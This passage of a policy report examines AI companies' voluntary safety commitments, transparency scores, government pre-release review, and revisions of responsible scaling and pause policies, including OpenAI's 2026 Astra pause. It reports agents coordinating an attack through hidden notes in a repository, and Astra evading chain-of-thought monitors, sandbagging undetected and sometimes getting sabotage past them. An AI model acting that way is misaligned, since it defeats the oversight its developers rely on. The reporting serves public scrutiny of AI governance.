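| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
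| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Has tested for every risk that the commitments list | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since companies sell capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of testing for all the listed risks, including help with weapons, hacking and harm to society. Both companies also had agreements giving a US government institute direct access to their models.

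A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. The researchers gave a zero whenever they didn't find enough public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. A company might sensibly keep such security measures private, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described some of theirs. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders might never have trained one.

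The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, although both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to what the commitments asked for. If so, much of what the scores measure would have happened without the White House. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show success, and that companies report publicly on how they meet them. The carmakers' braking pledge had these features, unlike chemical companies' Responsible Care programme.

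### Less openness in 2025

Since 2023, researchers at the Foundation Model Transparency Index have scored AI companies on 100 indicators, which cover safety and much else, from the sources of training data to models' effects on the economy. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

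Some of that fall comes from how the researchers did the scoring. They rewrote the indicators, added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, and collected the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic. In 2024 every company had submitted its own report, and many had disclosed new information in those reports. But most companies scored in both years also lost points, from two for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Some had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training. It did not do so in 2025, though it still had one of the highest scores.

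The index supports the distinction between publishing safety tests and letting outsiders check them. Companies ran a wide range of evaluations on their main models and usually disclosed them. However, they often explained little about their methods and left out details needed to repeat the tests, and only some gave outside evaluators access before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions will look more capable than it is, which makes the company look better on ordinary benchmarks but would exaggerate the danger on a test of dangerous knowledge.

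The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave IBM 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum it scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were all in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a bad rank but gain little from a very good one. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which also get better terms on the use of their data for training.

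Several companies also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later, which critics called thin. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish its model card until August. Researchers at rival companies criticised xAI publicly, but no gatekeeper stopped or delayed the release.

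Outsiders can still learn something from a late card, but it can't influence the decision to release the model, and customers may already have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI's reason is more worrying for the practice as a whole, because a developer that decides for itself which models are important enough to need a card can skip one without admitting to an exception.

### Why silence costs so little

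In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers will reveal the quality of their products without any law requiring it, provided that buyers can verify what they say. Sellers can then stay silent but can't lie, so buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose five companies have models that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If no company publishes its score, buyers assume the average, 60. The companies with 80 and 100 then gain by publishing, which lowers the average of the remaining companies to 40.

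| Scores of the silent companies | What buyers assume about a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Eventually only the company with the worst test results stays silent, and buyers infer from its silence that its results are the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. It would make publication a default that companies keep to without a regulator.

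The argument depends on several assumptions, and later economists showed what happens when one fails. If publishing costs the equivalent of 15 points, the company with 40 would end up with 25, less than the 30 it gets by staying silent, so two companies stay silent instead of one. Buyers may also be unsure whether a company has a result to reveal. If half of all companies never ran the test, and buyers assume an untested model is average, buyers value a silent company's model at about 51, so the companies with 20 and 40 can both hide among those that didn't test.

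A detailed report on an AI model's safety tests can give away trade secrets or help an attacker, and preparing it takes staff away from a launch. Outsiders rarely know which tests a company ran, so it can publish the reassuring results and omit the rest without leaving an obvious gap. Wan and colleagues found that most readers can't verify the results a company does publish, and a careful company gets no more credit than a careless one for claims that nobody can check.

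Buyers may also care little about safety test results. Someone who pays for help with programming is unlikely to be the victim of a biological weapon that a stranger builds with the same model, so the danger is an externality and the buyer has little reason to pay more for a safer model. Some buyers may even prefer the riskier result. A security firm wants a model that is good at finding ways into a network, and so does a criminal. The unravelling argument holds only if buyers agree on which results are good, and they disagree about hacking ability.

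The argument works better where its assumptions hold. All 16 companies that signed the White House commitments published their models' capabilities, which customers value and can try for themselves. The break-ins of 2026 may be another example. Anthropic and Meta admitted theirs within weeks of OpenAI's admission, after which silence would have looked worse. But victims or contractors could have revealed the breaches anyway, so the companies may have had less choice than a seller in the theory.

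Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can no longer skip this report, but they still choose their own tests, so the law does more to make them publish their safety work than to have it checked. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter in the rest of the country and abroad.

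### Government testing

Government testers could supply some of the missing verification because they can get access to the model itself and, in some cases, have classified knowledge about weapons. The US institute that had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By June 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI were also giving it models to test before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. These arrangements let the government check a company's results, but the public learns what the testers found only if the company or the government reveals it.

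President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a second, broader review. An earlier draft would have required developers to submit models 90 days before release. Trump rejected it on 21 May, saying it could weaken America's lead in AI, and companies had objected that mandatory tests would help Chinese rivals. The signed order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

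The same month, without a licensing law, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Forlini, this "effectively took" the models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on their security before they became available again. The Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre, is normally responsible for export controls on commercial technology. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

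Neither company had to do so, because the order described participation as voluntary. But a developer that had watched Anthropic lose two products had good reason to cooperate. In the adoption condition, the government had become a gatekeeper with a large g, and companies couldn't look up its rules. The export controls may have been a response to a specific danger in Anthropic's models, in which case other developers had less to fear, but without a public explanation they couldn't be sure.

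The order gave officials until 1 August to write the rules for the review. On 4 August they presented a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the White House said it had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling", objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan pieced together some of the contents from reports and an unnamed source:

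- The rules cover closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but define neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk clearly.
- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.
- Companies submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of officials reviews them.
- During the review the models stay in high-security environments that log every access, and the company's own staff may have only limited use of them.

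Limiting staff access would address a danger that a test just before release misses. According to an account that Nolan summarises, OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when AI agents working on security tasks with an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial attack methods and divided up the work. But the review would begin only when a model was almost finished, and those agents had been active well before the break-in became public.

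The rules also appear to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Testing before release matters more for open models because a developer can't recall downloaded copies if a danger emerges later, whereas it can switch off a closed model. A voluntary American review could hardly have bound Chinese companies, but it could have invited American companies that release open models.

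Some secrecy is reasonable. A published test for help with nuclear weapons could itself contain dangerous information, and a published threshold could help developers stay just below it. In a letter of 9 September, the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, accepted this point but asked the White House to publish the standards and procedures and withhold only what it had to (ARI, 2026). They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. While the rules stay private, an outsider who learns that a model was reviewed can't tell what it had to pass or whether it could have failed.

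### The September accord and its deadlines

The break-ins, along with calls from some company leaders to slow development, led to another White House agreement on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", agreeing to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give oversight staff enough authority, bring in independent evaluators, and have a board-level committee review the company's progress. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 agreement, did not sign this one. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start".

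The accord had no dates until December, when the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement, which names SpaceX instead of xAI. The last column below is an inference from their wording.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
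| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the company has announced a team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The roadmap, and later whether the company followed it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | That the company says it has them |
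| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | That the company says the committee met |

These dates make the accord easier to monitor than the 2023 commitments, because by February journalists can ask six companies whether they did five things. But a company could do all the hiring, announcing and meeting the accord calls for without making any model safer. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish and doesn't require anyone to publish their findings. As with Responsible Care, hiring auditors will probably change little unless someone defines what they must look for.

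In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding, while Stan calls the pledges voluntary. LaCasse says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, so the practical difference may be small. As with the June review, a company might still worry about displeasing a government that can restrict its sales.

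### A standards body without a regulator behind it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body that would decide what auditors of AI models should check. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in July, calling for an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

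The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. On that schedule, the accord's six signatories might have to hire auditors before anyone can certify those auditors. Meta signed the accord but is not one of the body's three founders. If the body's standards bound only its founders, companies that stayed out could release models sooner, and membership would become a greater disadvantage as those companies succeeded.

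The body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms run and fund. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to stay in business. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight for their body too, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration, and they went ahead without it. The plans journalists have described don't specify any enforcement powers. Without a legal requirement to belong, the body would be more like the chemical industry's association than FINRA.

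Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His worry is reasonable, because a demanding test takes a larger share of a small company's budget, and the founders of a standards body could choose tests that suit their own models. A weak body would harm competition less but would also protect the public less. Federal oversight could have eased both problems by giving the standards legal force and letting someone other than the founders object to them.

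If the authority published its tests and each model's results, outsiders could compare companies on the same scale, as they could with carmakers' brakes. It could do this without the power to punish companies, since the braking pledge had no penalties either. The reported plans do not show whether it would publish them.

The most recent agreement commits companies to less than any of these. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published ten principles developed from a September meeting that King Charles convened at Dumfries House in Scotland. The principles call for developers to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, whereas the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries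 House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to companies' "participants" in the discussions. The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They may influence people who write more detailed rules, but they contain no test or reporting duty that an outsider could use to show that a company had broken them.

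## Responsible scaling commitments: promises to stop when safeguards lag

A test for dangerous abilities protects people only if the company acts on a bad result. In 2023, AI developers began to write safety frameworks that set out in advance how they would act. Some also made a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. These promises went untested until 2025, when the leading developers' models began to come close to a capability threshold.

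### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic's rule on weapons is an example of an if-then commitment. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name was modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic had to show that its defences would withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and that criminals, terrorists and most other thieves were unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights. It expected the security work to occupy 5–10% of its staff.

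The policy required Anthropic to take these steps:

1. Test a model fully if it represented a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power, or if six months of smaller improvements had accumulated.
2. Decide whether the results showed that the model was well below the threshold. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed.
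3. Put the ASL-3 safeguards in place before release.
4. If they weren't ready, use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those failed too, withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was theft.
5. Train nothing as capable or more capable until ASL-3 security was ready.

Step 2 put the burden of proof on the company. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. According to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial. A rule that required proof of danger would have left the model without the extra safeguards all that time. Karnofsky helped invent these policies in 2023 and led the 2026 rewrite after joining Anthropic.

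The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic didn't have to pause. But it had relaxed the security standard that same month. ASL-3 no longer had to stop skilled employees with access to the weights. Previously, the only insiders it exempted were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people getting around the model's filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect it. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a requirement just when it has to meet it.

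Anthropic's first version, in September 2023, had tried to define the stopping point with numbers. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, using tests designed to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so that the tests trigger at 100. A model that narrowly avoids triggering them at 99 units is tested again at 396, and training stops there, before it reaches 600. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the sixfold margin, and that it had no technique for predicting such margins with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure.

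### From one company to twelve

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, working with Karnofsky. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) said in its announcement that it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would have to solve safety problems before they could build more powerful models. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

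Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks of their own by February 2025. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. For a while, a pause commitment was close to an industry norm, at least on paper. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Both are researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, but were giving their own views.

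Most of the frameworks were weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on how safety-critical industries manage risk. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve would have scored 52%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or to say at what capability they would stop development.

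A framework without a stopping point specifies what should trigger a response but is vague about what the response will be. That vagueness made frameworks easy to adopt, much as Responsible Care was easy for chemical companies to join, and it may be why frameworks spread so fast.

### The exceptions in the old promise

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (2023) made an unusually plain promise, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a safer developer's AI might be needed to prevent a catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does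 not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Version 2.0, released thirteen months later, allowed something close to that excuse. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk to the world, Anthropic could lower its own requirements because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky notes that METR's first description of these policies had recommended a similar escape clause.

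Many people who followed the company closely thought the promise was firmer than that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a sceptic that its conditions for pausing were "very clear". Both statements appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critical essay on the rewrite. Karnofsky disputes that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal of the idea, but he accepts that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

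### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought every developer should do. Anthropic would maintain ASL-3 protections or better. Stronger measures, such as security that could keep out hackers working for a government, became recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic said it could not "commit to following" on its own. Version 3.0 also dropped the general promise to stop if safeguards fell short.

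The change is clearest for a model that can do AI research well enough to double the pace of progress. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop training unless it could secure such a model against state-backed thieves. Under version 3.0, it could keep training, but it would run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and publish a risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert.

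Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, by which it meant one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and... | What version 3.0 promises |
|---|---|
| clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
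| strong evidence shows that every competitor with one has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| a competitor has one without strong safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from the first two, and it probably describes the situation Anthropic is most likely to face. Several companies have models of similar ability, and there is no agreement on what would count as containing the risk. Version 3.0 therefore keeps a commitment to pause mainly for conditions in which pausing would hurt Anthropic least.

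In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it would publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal ones that posed significantly greater risks. System cards describe one model at a time, but in a Risk Report Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the overall risk. If that explanation relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on safety policy, must approve it. Anthropic would also publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding goals and grade its own progress.

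### Anthropic's reasons

In its own assessment of the policy's earlier versions, Anthropic (2026) said they had made it develop better filters against weapons requests, that ASL-3 had proved practical to implement, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Governments had then drawn on those frameworks in writing laws. On this account, the race to the top partly succeeded.

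Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead its models reached what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed the quick tests of biological knowledge but nobody could show that they made an attack more likely. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models were available. The US government had meanwhile become more interested in competing than in regulating.

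The higher safety levels would also have been far more expensive than ASL-3. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the thresholds for the higher levels within two years. He saw no way to meet the requirements in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

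The main argument for the change is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do research on the best models. That could happen, but the argument also assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its models add. Every developer has reason to believe this about itself, and outsiders can't easily test it.

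Karnofsky also argues, more persuasively, that a threshold that triggers a ruinous requirement gives the company a reason to decide that its models haven't crossed it. Version 2.2 required extra safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The threshold still had some effect, because Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it never declared that a model had crossed it.

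### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the commitment when they decided whether to support Anthropic or work there, and that the company benefited from their trust. He points to an earlier case in which many people understood from Anthropic that it would not advance AI capabilities, and it then did. He expects that other companies will now find it easier to refuse to make sacrifices of their own.

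Yet neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should have paused just because the old policy required it. Habryka calls that policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic was right to abandon it but should be held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before a model made it necessary.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later warmed to it. They reason that Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still object that Anthropic mostly evaluates itself, since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. It must seek outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits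 a lot. They also think the company could have made less demanding binding commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

Anthropic formally kept to its rules, since the policy always allowed the board to revise it and no model had crossed one of the higher thresholds when the board did so. But others can't rely much on a promise that a company can cancel just before it becomes hard to keep. The change was a reversal, like Anthropic's switch to training on users' conversations by default. In terms of the adoption condition, the burden of keeping the promise rose steeply, and rivals' frameworks did little to offset it because few would have forced those companies to stop.

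### Four more revisions

Anthropic revised the policy again in April (twice), May and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 also clarified that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it. This is a statement of intent that nobody could show Anthropic had broken.

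Other changes concern the threshold for a highly capable model. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the rate of AI progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

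Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much. This makes sense given Anthropic's aim that the threshold mark the start of runaway acceleration. But it also means a company could automate much of its research without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress held steady.

Anthropic's thresholds also omit hacking. Version 2.2 listed it only as a capability to keep under assessment, and version 3.0 removed that listing without explanation. Six months later, hacking ability led OpenAI to slow down.

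### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models for several kinds of danger, including hacking. A model rated High needs safeguards before release. For a model rated Critical, the 2025 version of the framework also required OpenAI to stop development until it had specified safeguards suitable for that level. A model counts as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when told only the goal.

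On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical. The news site Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had committed to slowing its own model over hacking before. OpenAI's posts give this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls |
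| 18 August | Disclosed that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a security incident earlier in the summer had already led the company to stop some training for two weeks. The Critical finding therefore doesn't explain that pause, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to both the incident and the finding. The large run that restarted on 28 August appears to have been for later versions of Astra.

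The finding rested on demanding tests. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that measures whether models can write working attacks on known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and found two unreported flaws in the process. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

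OpenAI kept part of its promise. Like Anthropic with ASL-3, it acted as soon as it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold, without waiting for proof. It isolated the computers that ran code written by the model and began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and says that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

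It is less clear whether this was the halt the framework required. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra, but some continued throughout under the tighter controls. OpenAI could reply that the framework required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and that it let each piece of work resume once that work met them. OpenAI itself decided what the safeguards should be and when they were good enough. It restarted its largest run four days before it formally concluded that Astra was Critical, and released the model two days after that conclusion.

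OpenAI disclosed limits to the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once, though OpenAI has further filters behind them. In a simulated test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems, Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

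Monitoring is a weaker point. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI thinks the model is less likely to misbehave in the first place. That may be true, but Astra, the first model to need Critical safeguards, was also better than its predecessor at evading one of them.

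Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it confirms that the risks have really changed and publicly says it is making the adjustment. OpenAI didn't invoke this clause in its announcements about Astra. It had less need to, because it could meet its own standard in weeks, while Anthropic thought its higher standards might take years. The government had also recently taken two of Anthropic's models off the market, which gave OpenAI a reason to appear careful, and OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. The episode shows that a company will sometimes accept a short pause, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the safeguards took a year.

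### How outsiders grade the promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, so it isn't neutral about abandoned pause commitments, but seven outside experts assigned the grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
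|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. These four companies also have the best frameworks, and only companies that had made such pledges could weaken them. Anthropic's framework ranked first even after version 3.0, although the index recommended that it restore the pause commitment. xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. The index still recommended that Mistral and Z.ai publish full frameworks, although both had signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai as Zhipu.

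The evidence for these grades stops on 3 June, two months before OpenAI slowed work on Astra. The pause would probably have counted in OpenAI's favour, but it wouldn't have removed the clause about rivals. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed having the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three meant a joint pause by several companies in several countries, including China, under rules that each could verify. Nobody offered to go first, and the same difficulty had once held back HTTPS.

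### What became law

Governments have since made parts of these frameworks compulsory:

| Rule | In force | What it requires of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
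| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Write a framework, assess each model's risks against it and report to the EU's AI Office |

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU code or in another way. The American laws apply only to very large companies. New York's covers those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits. Auditors will probably have to judge a company mostly against the framework it wrote, as Responsible Care's auditors judged companies against their own goals.

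These rules protect what was already common practice. A company that has a framework can no longer quietly drop it, and one that has none must write one if it wants to keep selling to Californians. Anthropic regards this as one of its policy's main successes. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic's Risk Reports seem broadly consistent with what companies must now report to regulators in California and Europe, so even if Anthropic stopped publishing them, some of the same information would still reach officials.

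None of the rules restores a pause commitment like the one Anthropic dropped. The EU code comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect in January omits that ban.

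In California, a company must follow the framework it has published, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons on the day it released version 3.0. It also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so it can rewrite its voluntary promises without changing the document that regulators enforce.

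## Which conditions separate the defaults that lasted from those that did not

Outsiders can rarely put figures on the gains, penalties and costs in the adoption condition, but they can roughly judge six conditions that affect them:

- Direct gain: the default benefits the firm that adopts it, whatever others do.
- Visible: outsiders can see cheaply which firms have adopted it.
- Gatekeeper: someone can penalise the firms that haven't.
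- Cheaper over time: tools make the cost fall.
- Hard to drop: people would notice the removal, and it would cost the firm something.
- Safe from rivals: the default doesn't cost a firm more when its rivals abstain.

The table applies these conditions to the eight cases. Encryption and the industry pledges take two rows each because their halves ended differently.

| Case | Direct gain | Visible | Gatekeeper | Cheaper over time | Hard to drop | Safe from rivals | Outcome |
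|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
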